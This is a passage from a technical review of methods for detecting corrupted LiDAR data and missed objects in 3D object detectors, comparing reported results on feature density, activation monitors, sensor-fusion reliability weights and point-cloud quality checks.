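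Detecting corruption from a network's features only works if the features still contain traces of it. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) describes a problem called feature collapse. A network trained to classify can discard any information that isn't needed for classification, so unusual inputs may end up with the same features as ordinary ones. One remedy is to constrain the network so that distances between features reflect distances between inputs. Another is to train an extra branch to reconstruct the input from the features. In the paper's tests on rotated images of digits, strengthening the constraint clearly improved the signal only for the reconstruction method.

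A detector that finds a car equally well with and without noise has probably learned to give both versions similar features. Some collapse of this kind is desirable, but it leaves little difference for a density estimate to detect. Greater robustness may therefore weaken this signal, as it does the confidence score. The effect may be smaller in early layers, whose features follow the input more closely.

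### Feature density in a LiDAR detector

Beemelmanns and colleagues ran the most detailed test on a LiDAR detector, in the same nuScenes experiments that produced the results on predicted box variance. Their detector processes each frame with 900 "queries", lists of 256 numbers that it refines into descriptions of possible objects. They ran the trained detector on its training frames and kept the final queries that matched real objects. They then fitted one density per class to these queries with a normalizing flow, a network that learns to reshape a bell curve into the distribution of the data. For each new query, they computed the log-density and expressed it as the number of standard deviations $d$ above or below the average log-density on clean calibration frames.

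They use $d$ to correct the confidence scores and the predicted variances. For temperature scaling, the corrected temperature is

$$T(d) = T\,\bigl(1 + \gamma \tanh(s\,d)\bigr),$$

where $T$ and $s$ come from clean calibration data and $\gamma$ is 0.2. This temperature differs between boxes, so it can change their order. The researchers also added density to Platt scaling, which rescales the logit and adds a constant, and to isotonic regression, which fits a staircase-shaped curve from scores to probabilities.

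The table gives the calibration error of the scores, in percent, on clean frames and on the six corruptions used in the test of predicted box variance. Without calibration, the error was 15.5% on clean frames and 22.5% on corrupted ones.

| Calibration | Clean | Clean, with density | Corrupted | Corrupted, with density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, per class | 7.8 | 7.4 | 13.4 | 13.0 |
| Platt, per class | 2.3 | 2.2 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
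| Isotonic, per class | 1.9 | 1.8 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Isotonic, all classes together | 9.9 | 5.2 | 15.7 | 10.0 |

Density helped in every row, but with a separate calibration for each class the gain on corrupted frames was only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. Ordinary Platt scaling accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The large gain from density in the last row probably has little to do with corruption, since the proportional gain was even larger on clean frames. In that row, density may mostly compensate for the missing class information.

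These gains may be small because the method limits how far the density can change a score, even if the density itself reacts strongly to corruption. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the temperature can rise by at most 20%. If $T$ is 1, the score of a box with a logit of 4 can fall from 0.982 to no lower than 0.966, however unusual the box's features are. The researchers chose this limit to prevent excessive corrections, which is sensible for calibration, but it makes the corrected score a worse alarm than $d$ itself would be.

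The predicted variances are more informative. The supplement by Beemelmanns and colleagues lists the results for each corruption. The centre columns give the miscalibration area for the box centre, in percent, after rescaling the variances for each class.

| Corruption | Score error, Platt | Score error, with density | Centre area | Centre area, with density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 7.2 | 7.4 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
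| Fog | 6.5 | 6.3 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Motion blur | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Lost points | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Lost beams | 8.6 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Spatial misalignment | 10.8 | 9.9 | 7.6 | 8.9 |

The density correction halved the area in snow and with lost points. Here it can raise a variance by at most 15%, or the standard deviation by about 7%. The uncorrected area of 4.5% in snow means that errors were about 1.15 times as large as predicted, if they were too large throughout. Applying the full correction to every box would then reduce the area to 2.3%, close to the measured 2.2%. Snow therefore probably lowered the density of most boxes enough to bring the correction close to its limit. This is the best evidence that feature density responds to a corrupted point cloud, but it is indirect, and refitting the other coefficients may have contributed to the reduction.

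Spatial misalignment is the exception, where density makes the variances worse. A car that keeps its shape but appears in the wrong place probably still has familiar features. The confidence score has the same weakness when the whole point cloud shifts.

Beemelmanns and colleagues' only evidence that density itself drifts under corruption comes from a camera detector given increasingly bright images. Density can also fall for reasons other than corruption. They fitted it only to queries that matched real objects, so a false box on a clean frame may score low. Density also improved calibration when they trained the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore (error fell from 5.1% to 3.6% with isotonic regression), which suggests that density responds to a change of city. An alarm based on density might therefore go off whenever the car drives somewhere new.

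Computing time is not a serious obstacle. The normalizing flow took 9.0 ms for a batch of 300 queries. A Gaussian mixture, which describes the features with several bell curves, took 0.6 ms and calibrated the scores almost as well (7.0%, against 6.8% for the flow).

*OCCUQ* (2025) applies feature density to 3D occupancy prediction, which estimates what fills each small block of space instead of drawing boxes around objects. In an example scene, density showed high uncertainty around a construction site with rare road signs, while the baseline methods did not. Because occupancy prediction also covers blocks where a detector would find no object, this signal could in principle flag places where a detector missed one. However, the example involves a rare scene rather than a sensor fault.

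### Unknown objects in clean scans

The largest reported advantage for a feature-based signal comes from LiDAR segmentation on SemanticKITTI, a version of KITTI with a class label for every point. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* tests whether uncertainty can detect objects outside the 19 training classes, such as trash bins, placards and animals.

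The method projects each scan onto a range image and computes 32 features per pixel. It models each class as a mixture of two Gaussians over these features and assigns each pixel to the class with the highest density. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, it treats the means and variances of the Gaussians as uncertain, samples 20 versions of them, and classifies the pixel with each version. The uncertainty is the entropy of the 20 resulting classes, so it is zero if they are all the same.

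| Signal | AUROC | False alarms at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax score | 0.704 | 76.0% |
| Entropy, Monte Carlo dropout | 0.736 | 75.9% |
| Entropy, deep ensemble | 0.730 | 76.5% |
| Entropy, one Gaussian mixture | 0.876 | 48.8% |
| Votes of 20 Gaussian mixtures | 0.911 | 40.1% |

At a recall of 95%, the ensemble was no better than a single softmax score, while the new method cut the false alarm rate from about 76% to 40%. Most of that improvement came from replacing the usual last layer with a Gaussian mixture, and the remaining 9 percentage points came from drawing 20 versions.

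This result is weaker evidence for feature density than it may seem, because neither of the last two signals is the density itself. Both depend on which class has the highest density, and a pixel can be far from every class but still clearly closest to one. Suppose two classes have means of 0 and 4 on a single feature, both with variance 1. A pixel with a value of 20 is very unlikely under either class, but it is $e^{72}$ times more likely under the second than the first, so the entropy is almost zero. Drawing different variances helps somewhat, because small differences in variance have a larger effect far from the mean.

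More importantly, the test uses unknown objects in clean scans, so it doesn't show whether the method can detect corrupted input. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes semantic shift, in which new kinds of object appear, from covariate shift, in which the input changes but the classes stay the same. A trash bin missing from the training classes is a semantic shift, and Gaussian noise on a familiar car is a covariate shift.

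Even on clean scans, the method wrongly flags 40% of ordinary pixels when it is set to catch 95% of unknown ones. Many of the wrongly flagged pixels belong to thin or ambiguous structures such as poles and fences. Sparse, noisy scans would probably make more objects ambiguous, which might help detect corrupted frames but would make unknown objects harder to find.

### Feature density on corrupted street images

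Postels and colleagues did test feature density on corrupted input, although they used camera images. They trained networks to label every pixel of street scenes and then measured how well different signals separated correctly labelled pixels from wrong ones. One test used synthetic corruptions of Cityscapes, a set of photographs from German and neighbouring cities. The other used the driving simulator CARLA, with gradually changing daylight and rain. These are the AUROC values over all severities, including clean images:

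| Signal | Corrupted Cityscapes | CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| Density, with distance constraint | 0.731 | 0.467 |
| Density, with reconstruction | 0.729 | 0.744 |

Both density methods did worse than the ensemble and even ordinary softmax entropy. In CARLA, one did worse than chance. Postels and colleagues attribute these results to the features containing a lot of information irrelevant to whether a prediction is correct. For example, a red evening sky may produce very unusual features without making the road harder to recognise.

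The result is consistent with their finding that such methods often detect unfamiliar data well, because density is better suited to detecting unusual inputs than wrong pixel predictions. If corruption makes every feature in a frame look strange, low density may correctly indicate that the frame is corrupted but give little help in finding the wrong boxes. The evidence favours the detector's outputs for judging individual boxes. Feature density is more promising for whole frames, but for LiDAR detectors this is still a guess because no one has measured it.

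### Activation monitors

An activation monitor learns from labelled examples which features accompany failures, so it doesn't have to treat unusual features as a sign of failure. It can also run on a frame where the detector has found nothing, which makes it one of the few candidates for detecting missed objects.

According to *TRIM*, Yatbaz and colleagues showed in 2024 that early layers of a LiDAR detector are more informative for this purpose than its final features. The suggested reason is that early layers keep a finer spatial resolution, which suits sparse point clouds. A pedestrian may cover only a few cells on the early feature map and almost disappear by the last one. Later versions of the monitor focused on safety-critical regions, but all judged each frame separately.

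*TRIM*, by Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, adds information from recent frames. It takes activations from an early and a middle layer of an unchanged CenterPoint detector on nuScenes, and optionally from a third layer near the end. The activations at each layer form a stack of maps called channels, and TRIM reduces each channel to five numbers: its mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. The early and middle layers together have 384 channels, which gives 1,920 numbers per frame. A small network takes these numbers for four frames covering 1.5 seconds and predicts whether the detector is missing an object in the current frame.

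A frame counts as an error if CenterPoint misses at least one labelled road user in a corridor that reaches 50 m ahead and 5.5 m to either side. A miss means no box of the right class, with a score of at least about 0.1, lies within 3 m of the object, so a badly placed box can count as a miss. Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 (15%) were errors.

| Signal | AUROC | False alarms at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
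| Low maximum confidence | 0.436 | 95.7% |
| Low maximum confidence, four-frame average | 0.423 | 95.9% |
| Distance to error-free training frames | 0.617 | 87.4% |
| TRIM, one frame | 0.686 | 81.8% |
| TRIM, four frames | 0.704 | 75.9% |

The confidence baseline did worse than chance. It treats a frame as suspicious if its highest confidence score is low, but frames with missed objects tended to have higher top scores than the others. The researchers think this is probably because these frames contain more objects, which tends to raise the highest score.

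A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose each object independently has a 30% chance of scoring above 0.9 and a 2% chance of being missed. With two objects, there is about a 51% chance that at least one scores above 0.9 and a 4% chance that at least one is missed. With ten objects, these chances rise to 97% and 18%. Crowded frames therefore have both more misses and higher maximum scores, even if confidence works well for each object.

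The AUROC of 0.436 is a good reason not to use the maximum score to find missed objects, but it does not rule out other uses of confidence. The lowest score, the mean or the number of low-scoring boxes might have done better. Reversing the baseline, so that a high maximum signals a missed object, would give an AUROC of 0.564.

If crowded frames have more misses, part of TRIM's AUROC could come from estimating how crowded the frame is. Activation statistics probably make this easy, since more objects should produce more strong activations. The experiment has no baseline that counts boxes or points, so it can't separate this effect from actually detecting missed objects.

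TRIM's false-alarm rate is also too high for it to act alone. At 95% recall, it would catch about 872 of the 918 error frames but also flag about 3,870 of the 5,101 good ones. Only 18% of its alarms would be real, barely more than the 15% from picking frames at random. Lowering the recall to 50% reduces the false-alarm rate to 24%, but about 73% of the alarms would still be false. The paper therefore presents TRIM as an addition to other evidence that takes little computation.

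The memory helped a little, raising the AUROC by 0.018. Retraining with different random seeds changed the result by only about 0.003, but that doesn't account for the choice of driving scenes. On the 140 validation scenes, the AUROC was 0.736, so a different set of scenes may matter more than the memory does. (The researchers also used the validation scenes to choose settings, which could explain some of the gap.)

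The results for individual layers agree with the earlier work. With four frames, the middle layer alone reached an AUROC of 0.694, the early layer 0.661 and the late layer 0.637. Adding the late layer to the other two lowered the AUROC from 0.704 to 0.692.

A version using all three layers could also predict errors half a second ahead, with an AUROC of 0.697, and 1.5 seconds ahead, with an AUROC of 0.687. The monitor could get much of this result just by detecting current errors that persist. For example, the object detector may miss a parked car hidden behind a van and still miss it a second later.

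TRIM adds little computation. The statistics take less than 1 ms on a fast graphics card, and the small network takes 0.16 ms on an ordinary processor. But the experiment included no injected corruption. Noise would probably change the activation statistics, but a monitor trained on clean frames has not learned to treat that change as a warning. It might even confuse the activations of a noisy frame with those of a quiet street.

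### Reliability estimates in fusion systems

Some systems that combine LiDAR with cameras estimate how much to rely on each sensor. Unlike the monitors above, these networks are trained on damaged input, so they can learn what a fault looks like.

Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, trained such a system in CARLA. They damage the input artificially and record the damage to each cell as a number $M$ between 0 (intact) and 1 (destroyed). For every cell, the network outputs an uncertainty scale $V$, and its training target is

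$$V_{\text{target}} = V_{\text{clean}}\, e^{\alpha M}.$$

The LiDAR branch has two such outputs. One belongs to a map of the road and has $\alpha = 3$, which makes the target for a destroyed cell 20 times the clean value. The other belongs to the object detector and has $\alpha = 4.6$, for a factor of 100. The system uses the scales to suppress individual cells and to divide its overall trust between LiDAR and camera. The table shows the response to LiDAR faults in the upper third of the severities tested for each:

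| LiDAR fault | Mean damage | Scale relative to clean | Change in LiDAR trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| False returns across the whole frame | 100% | 57.9 times | −0.47 |
| Blocked wedge | 64% | 37.7 times | −0.33 |
| Gaussian noise on occupied cells | 54% | 5.7 times | −0.16 |
| Points lost with distance | 52% | 6.2 times | −0.10 |
| Dust-like false returns in patches | 18% | 3.2 times | −0.02 |

The scale broadly rises with severity. The gap between the blocked wedge and the noise is large mainly because the target is exponential, so destroying some cells completely raises the average scale more than partly damaging all of them. If both outputs met their targets exactly, the average scale would rise about 60-fold for a destroyed frame and about 39-fold for a wedge that destroyed 64% of the cells. The measured values are very close to these figures.

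The network has therefore learned to reproduce the damage labels for faults it trained on. This shows that a network can recognise a corrupted LiDAR image if its training includes the right examples, but not how it would respond to an unfamiliar fault. Tao and colleagues tested on new routes and heavier damage, and in one experiment they masked random cells or ellipses that didn't exactly match any training fault. In that experiment, the average weight on LiDAR features fell steadily from 0.25 to 0.01 as damage rose from 0 to 90%. All of these tests were in simulation.

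A shift in camera colours left the scale almost unchanged, at 1.1 times its clean value. The researchers suggest that the network's features are insensitive to colour shifts. Another possible reason is that the system's designers gave this fault a damage label of only 11%, for which the training target is just 1.4 times the clean value.

Dust-like false returns, the fault most similar to salt-and-pepper noise, raised the LiDAR scale by a factor of 3.2 but hardly affected overall trust. This is mostly by design, because the system computes trust from the 25th percentile of the scales. Damage confined to a small part of the frame therefore doesn't affect trust and is handled in the individual cells instead. An alarm based on trust would miss this fault, but one based on the highest scale in the frame might catch it. The researchers report only average scales, so the false-alarm rate of either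 alarm is unknown.

When the signal is completely lost, the scale is still high, but the system can no longer distinguish reliable cells from unreliable ones. Tao and colleagues recommend adding a separate sensor-health signal or a fallback driving mode for this case. Their system never reduces overall trust in a sensor below 0.15, so that it keeps any useful local information. This minimum is reasonable for a partly damaged LiDAR but not for a dead one, whose remaining influence the system has to remove by suppressing individual cells.

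*Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) uses a less direct estimate. Its detector, Grace-BEV, converts camera images into a bird's-eye view (BEV) in two ways, one guided by LiDAR and one independent of it. A small network called a router takes the average and maximum of each LiDAR feature channel and outputs a weight between 0 and 1 for the LiDAR-guided version. A quarter of the training samples have an empty point cloud, but the router gets no damage labels and learns whatever weight improves detection.

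On nuScenes, the average weight fell from 0.81 on clean frames to about 0.49 on frames with no LiDAR points. It generally declined as the damage increased, but the distributions for clean, mildly damaged and severely damaged frames overlapped substantially, so a low weight on a single frame is weak evidence of a fault. The weight also rises with point density, so an open road with few reflecting surfaces could lower it too. Zhang and colleagues state that the weight is not a calibrated estimate of LiDAR reliability.

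The weight of 0.49 is also hard to reconcile with another result in the paper. With the LiDAR missing, the router achieved a mean average precision of 32.8, while a fixed weight of 0.5 gave only 24.1. The router takes only LiDAR features as input, and an empty point cloud should always produce the same features, so the router's weight should be constant. A constant weight of 0.49 should perform almost exactly like 0.5. Forcing the weight to 0 gave 31.6, much closer to the router's result, so the true weight without LiDAR may have been lower than reported.

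Zhang and colleagues also replaced the router with simple rules that set the weight from the raw points. Averaged over five sensor failures, a fixed weight of 0.5 gave a mean average precision of 35.5, a rule based on the number of points per occupied cell gave 45.1, and the router gave 48.9. The point-counting rule achieved about 70% of the router's improvement over the fixed weight. They had trained the rest of the detector with the router, which probably put the simple rules at a disadvantage.

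## Tests that examine the point cloud without the detector

Zhang and colleagues' point-counting rule succeeded, which suggests that one can learn a good deal about a fault from the raw points alone. Goelles, Schlager and Muckenhuber (2020), in *Fault Detection, Isolation, Identification and Recovery (FDIIR) Methods for Automotive Perception Sensors*, list eight kinds of check for such sensors, one of which uses only the sensor's own output. Such a check needs no object labels and still works when the detector finds nothing in a frame.

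### Spatial autocorrelation and intensity

The quality score in *Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* (2023) needs no training. The method places each point on an image with the horizontal angle along one axis and the vertical angle along the other, and divides this image into cells. For each cell it calculates the spatial autocorrelation of the distances:

$$I = \frac{N}{W}\,\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,(r_i-\bar r)(r_j-\bar r)}{\sum_{i}(r_i-\bar r)^2},$$

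where $r_i$ is the distance to point $i$, $\bar r$ is the mean distance in the cell, $N$ is the number of points, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of a pair and $W$ is the sum of the weights. A pair adds to the total if both points are nearer than average or both are farther away. It subtracts if one is nearer and the other farther.

The researchers suggest weighting pairs of points either equally or by the inverse square of the angle between them. Equal weights can't work, because the deviations from the mean add up to zero, which makes $I$ equal to $-1/(N-1)$ whatever the distances are.

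With inverse-square weights, $I$ depends on how the distances are arranged. If four neighbouring beams measure 10, 10, 20 and 20 m, as they might at the edge of a parked car with a wall behind it, $I = 0.11$. If they measure 10, 20, 10 and 20 m, $I = -0.72$. The variance is 25 m² in both cases.

Real surfaces are mostly continuous, so neighbouring beams usually return similar distances. False points break this pattern because their distances are unrelated to their neighbours'. In a well-filled cell, completely random distances only lower $I$ to about zero. The most negative values come from nearly empty cells, because the method sets $I$ to −1 for a single point and the formula gives −1 for any two points at different distances. A few stray points in a patch of sky can therefore lower the score more than the same points in front of a building.

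The method then multiplies each cell's value by

$$K = \exp\!\left(k\,\frac{\max(0,\ \gamma_{\text{ref}}-\bar\gamma)}{\gamma_{\text{ref}}}\right),$$

where $\bar\gamma$ is the mean intensity in the cell, $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$ is a normal value for that sensor and $k$ is a constant. The score of the frame is the average of $K \cdot I$ over all cells. Each sensor needs its own reference value, since, according to *Autoware in Construction* (2026), intensity ranges differ even between models from the same manufacturer.

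This multiplier amplifies positive autocorrelations as well as negative ones. With $k = 2$ and half the normal intensity, $K$ is 2.7, which turns −0.3 into −0.8 and 0.3 into 0.8. Dim points in a tight cluster would therefore raise the score, although the researchers added the multiplier partly to detect clustered noise in heavy rain. It can help only if enough cells already have negative autocorrelations.

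### The cellular tower and the false alarms

The researchers tested the score on trucks carrying two LiDAR models, with wavelengths of 905 nm and 1,550 nm. One of the 1,550 nm units had faulty electromagnetic shielding. As it passed a cellular tower, interference filled its field of view with sparse, mostly dim false points. Both the score and the autocorrelation without the intensity multiplier dropped clearly for about 10 seconds.

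The average variance of the distances within each cell peaked near the tower, but it also peaked at times when the point cloud was normal. Variance is high wherever a cell contains both a near object and a distant background, which is common on an ordinary road. It is zero for a cell with a single point, so the measure cannot detect a lone false point in the sky.

Variance can work in simpler surroundings. In *Hybrid Aerial-Ground Vehicle Autonomy in GPS-denied Environments* (2024), a robot drove through tunnels and mines, where distances varied much less along the walls than in dust clouds, so a variance filter could separate the two.

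The plain autocorrelation was enough to reveal heavy rain in data from the 905 nm LiDAR, which recorded scattered droplets and splashes. The 1,550 nm LiDAR lost many of its points and recorded clustered noise close to the truck. Its autocorrelation hardly changed, and the rain stood out only with the intensity multiplier, so enough cells must have been negative for the multiplier to work.

The researchers scored about 82,800 frames across the whole dataset and inspected those that scored below −0.4. About 16,000 of these contained noticeable noise and about 250 did not, so 1.5% of the alarms were false. Nearly all the false alarms came from nearby passing vehicles, power lines and vegetation, which leave few or scattered points in a cell. A stricter threshold of −1.0 removed over 99% of the false alarms but kept just over 15% of the real ones.

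These figures don't include a miss rate, because nobody inspected the frames that scored above −0.4. Real alarms also make up a surprisingly high 19% of the frames, given that only 7% of the recording time was rainy or foggy. Either dust and unexplained noise were very common, or one of the figures is wrong.

### Learning what normal scans look like

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then approximately reconstructs it. If it is trained only on normal data, its reconstruction error should be larger on unusual data, so this method doesn't require examples of every fault.

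Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over*, used such a test to decide when a tunnel robot should switch from LiDAR to radar navigation. They summarise each scan in 12 numbers. Six describe how many points there are and how they fill blocks 3 m wide, and two describe the intensity. The other four are the age of the scan, the gap between the LiDAR and radar position estimates, the movement of the cloud's centre, and the robot's rotation.

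The autoencoder is an LSTM, a network designed for sequences, and it processes 100 scans at a time, or 20 seconds of data at about five scans per second. Mukherjee and colleagues trained it on a single normal run and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the reconstruction errors from normal data. The alarm goes off when the average of the last 50 errors exceeds this threshold. A separate rule triggers the switch if no new scan has arrived for 1.5 seconds, because an autoencoder that runs only when a scan arrives can't detect a complete loss of data.

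In dense smoke, the robot switched to radar at 78 seconds, 52 seconds before the LiDAR data stopped. Without the six spatial numbers, it switched only at 125 seconds, so most of the early warning came from the amount and distribution of the points. Removing the two intensity numbers delayed the switch only slightly, to 80 seconds.

The test had only two normal runs and two in smoke. Neither normal run caused a switch, but one of them was the training run. For the second smoke run, the paper gives a switching time of about 35 seconds, well before the data stopped at about 90 seconds, but elsewhere it attributes the switch to the rule about missing scans, which contradicts that timing. The experiment measured navigation, not object detection, and included no Gaussian noise.

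In *Quantifying point cloud realism through adversarially learned latent representations*, Triess, Peter and colleagues (2021) trained a network to judge whether small neighbourhoods of points look real, simulated or distorted, then added Gaussian noise to the distances in simulated scans. A few centimetres of noise raised the scans' realism score, because real sensors also have some ranging error. Only larger noise lowered it. A check that learns from real data may therefore accept small Gaussian noise as normal.

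The method also found a region of a real scan where the researchers had added noise, but it gave low scores to some valid scenes, including a road with overhanging branches and extreme changes in height.

### Classifying the corruption and choosing a filter

In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of LiDAR Odometry and Localization*, Yang, Pham and Yang (2024) trained a classifier on examples of each fault. They converted each scan into a 64 by 1,024 pixel range image that recorded distance and intensity, and a small network with three convolutional layers assigned the image to one of seven classes. They trained the network on one KITTI drive and tested it on another.

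| Class | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| Clean | 90.0% |
| Fog | 80.8% |
| Rain or snow | 98.3% |
| Uniform or Gaussian noise | 100% |
| False points throughout the space | 100% |
| Extra points in local patches | 100% |
| Missing points in local patches | 97.8% |

This is the most direct evidence that a check on the input can detect Gaussian noise. But the 10% error rate on clean frames would be a serious problem for an alarm, because if one frame in a thousand is corrupted, about 99% of the alarms would be false. These errors affect the pipeline itself less, because it often labels the misclassified clean frames as having extra local points, and it has a filter only for noise.

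That filter is a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces and is designed to preserve edges. Choosing a filter by type of corruption makes sense because Li, Sun and colleagues found on KITTI that deleting isolated points helped against outliers but did harm under Gaussian noise.

Yang and colleagues tested the pipeline on odometry, which estimates a vehicle's movement from successive scans. False points raised the position error of one system, KISS-ICP, from under 0.6% to over 80%, and filtering brought it back to its level on clean data. Filtering also improved the results of DeLORA, a learned system, but DeLORA still performed much worse than on clean data.

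Nobody has shown that the full pipeline helps a 3D object detector. *Understanding and Repairing Cooperative Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) places weather filters in front of detectors, but it gives the system the type of weather being simulated, so the system doesn't have to classify the weather itself.

A classifier with fixed classes also has to assign every unfamiliar fault to one of them. Yang and colleagues define impulse noise in their benchmark, but it isn't one of the classifier's classes. The classifier might label it as Gaussian noise, false points or clean.

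### Keeping a confidence value for each point

The checks described so far use the finished point cloud, but a single-photon LiDAR has more information before it produces one. For each pixel, it counts the photons that arrive in each short time interval and calculates the distance from the interval with the most photons. Ordinary processing then discards the other counts.

*Robust 3D Object Detection using Probabilistic Point Clouds from Single-Photon LiDARs* stores with each point the share of photons that fall in the peak interval. If 60 of 100 photons fall in that interval, the point gets a probability of 0.6, and its distance is probably right.

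In strong sunlight, this number can't reliably separate real points from stray ones. When there are 100 background photons for every laser photon, the peak can be an interval with just two of the 101 photons, and the point gets a probability of 0.02 whether it lies on a pedestrian or in empty air. The researchers therefore also add up the probabilities of up to 64 neighbouring points within a radius of 0.2 m, divide the sum by 64, and delete the point if the result is below 0.003. A point with 64 neighbours at 0.02 scores 0.02 and is kept, while a stray point with only two such neighbours scores about 0.0006 and is deleted.

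For detectors that represent the scene with a sample of points, the sample is also restricted to points with a probability above 0.01. Without this restriction, the usual sampling rule picks many stray points because it favours points far from one another.

The table shows average precision on KITTI with simulated photon counts and a laser signal one hundredth as strong as the background. Every version of each detector was trained on the same mixture of noise levels.

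| Detector and class | All peaks kept | Weak peaks deleted | Probabilistic points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN, cars | 60.0 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| PV-RCNN, pedestrians | 47.1 | 49.2 | 55.4 |
| PointPillars, cars | 54.4 | 54.2 | 56.4 |
| PointPillars, pedestrians | 41.6 | 40.9 | 45.8 |

Pedestrian detection improved most. In indoor scenes, VoteNet, a detector that reads raw points, improved from 17.0 to 38.5 at a signal-to-background ratio of 0.02. The researchers suggest that voxel and pillar detectors gain less because stray points usually land in different cells from the real surfaces, so they do less damage. The extra processing took about 8 ms per indoor scene, while separate denoising networks took hundreds of milliseconds.

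These results show that confidence from the sensor can improve detection, but the experiments didn't test it as a signal of corrupted input. The average probability over a frame would probably fall in strong sunlight, but also when the scene contains many dark or distant objects. The method also needs the photon counts, which most finished point clouds no longer contain.

### Small noise on every point and a few large errors

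The autocorrelation score should respond weakly to small Gaussian noise on most surfaces. If the clean distances in a well-filled cell have variance $V$ and the noise has variance $s^2$, the noise multiplies the autocorrelation by roughly

$$\frac{V}{V+s^2}.$$

Along the side of a car, the distances in a cell might have a standard deviation of 0.5 m. Noise of 10 cm then lowers the autocorrelation by only 4%. On a wall that faces the sensor, where the standard deviation might be 5 cm, the same noise lowers it by 80%. The frame's response to noise would therefore depend on how many surfaces face the LiDAR.

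Large errors matter more because the formula squares them. Dong and colleagues' crosstalk corruption moves 2% of the points by a typical distance of 3 m. The movement along the beam alone adds as much variance as 42 cm of Gaussian noise on every point. Li, Wang and colleagues' impulse noise moves 10% of the points by 0.2 m, which adds only as much variance as 6 cm of Gaussian noise, so the score might miss it on most surfaces.

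The tunnel autoencoder would probably miss small Gaussian noise. Noise of 10 cm moves only about 8% of points out of a 3 m block, and others move in to replace them. The number of points and their intensities stay the same. Scattered false points would be much easier to detect because they would land in blocks that are normally empty.

| Method | Small Gaussian noise on every point | A few large errors |
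|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation and intensity | Weak response on most surfaces (inferred) | Clear response to interference and scattered rain (tested on the road) |
| Tunnel autoencoder | Almost no response (inferred) | Response if false points fill empty space (inferred) |
| Realism score | A few centimetres can look normal, larger noise lowers the score (tested on simulated scans) | Unknown |
| Corruption classifier | 100% correct for noise types in its training (tested) | 100% correct for added false points (tested), unknown for impulse noise |
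| Probabilistic points | No response if the photon peak stays sharp (inferred) | Removes many stray points (tested as a filter, not as an alarm) |

The classifier has the best results for both types of noise, but only because it was trained on both. Yang and colleagues also report one accuracy per class, without separating mild from severe noise, so the 100% accuracy may not apply to noise of 1 or 2 cm.

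### Alarms without harm, and harm without alarms

An input check can correctly flag corrupted data even when the software that uses the data works normally. Yang and colleagues found that the localization system LocNDF lost no accuracy under any of their 18 corruptions. A vehicle running only LocNDF would not have needed any of the classifier's alarms.

A test that examines only the point cloud can flag frames that an object detector still handles well. SECOND's average precision hardly fell when Li, Sun and colleagues added false points to KITTI frames. Yang and colleagues' classifier, which never missed added false points in its own test, might well flag all of those frames.

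*Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, 2026) tested five detectors on recordings of real snow, in which snowflakes made up between 0.7% and 28% of the points. Average precision for cars rose as the snow got heavier. The snowflakes did some harm, since filtering them out raised average precision by 6.7% on average, but cars in the snowier frames also returned more points, probably because snow had settled on them. An alarm based on the number of snowflakes would have gone off most often when the detectors were finding cars most reliably. On a second snow dataset, filtering made almost no difference.

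None of these checks can identify which boxes are wrong. The autocorrelation and realism scores have local values, which could locate noise, for example on the left side of the road. But a box in a noisy region may still be correct, and the detector can miss a pedestrian in a clean one. Signals from the detector are more useful for finding these errors because they depend on how it processed the points.

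Signals from the detector may even be better than tests of the input alone at recognising corruption. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) trained a monitor on the internal features of camera detectors to recognise degraded images. The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.97 at the highest severity and at least 0.88 at the lowest, and outperformed image-quality measures that don't use the detector. There is no equivalent comparison for LiDAR.

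Some serious faults leave the point cloud looking normal, such as the shift of the whole cloud that reduced SECOND's coverage to zero. Several other checks that Goelles and colleagues list could catch such a shift because they compare the LiDAR with a map, another vehicle or a second sensor.

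## Evidence from recorded rain, fog, distance and dirty sensors

A recording made in rain is harder to interpret than a point cloud with injected noise, which differs from its clean original in only one property. The rain recording has no dry copy, and its street and traffic differ from those in any other recording. The few tests on real data still give fairly clear results. Confidence ranks boxes about as well in rain as in clear weather, but the scores hardly change with the weather. With mud or oil on the sensor, some detectors give false boxes scores above 0.9.

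### Choosing a threshold in one condition and using it in another

The most careful of these tests is in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, which Milin Patel and Rolf Jung published in October 2026. They trained four PointPillars networks on KITTI and another four on nuScenes, and merged the car boxes of each group with the three-out-of-four vote described earlier. Each merged box gets two warning signals:

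$$u_e = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k, \qquad u_s = 1 - \text{mean IoU of all pairs of boxes}.$$

Here $s_k$ is the confidence score from network $k$, or zero if that network found no box. If the four networks give a car scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, then $u_e$ is 0.2. If three of them give it 0.8 and the fourth misses it, $u_e$ is 0.4. The first signal is one minus the average confidence score of the four networks, so this is close to a direct test of confidence on real recordings. The second signal measures how much the boxes differ in position and size.

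The vehicle accepts a box if its signal is at or below a threshold. A box is correct if its IoU with a labelled car is at least 0.5. Patel and Jung calculate the share of accepted boxes that are wrong in each frame, average these shares over all frames, and require the average to stay below a limit, such as 1%. A frame with no accepted boxes counts as zero.

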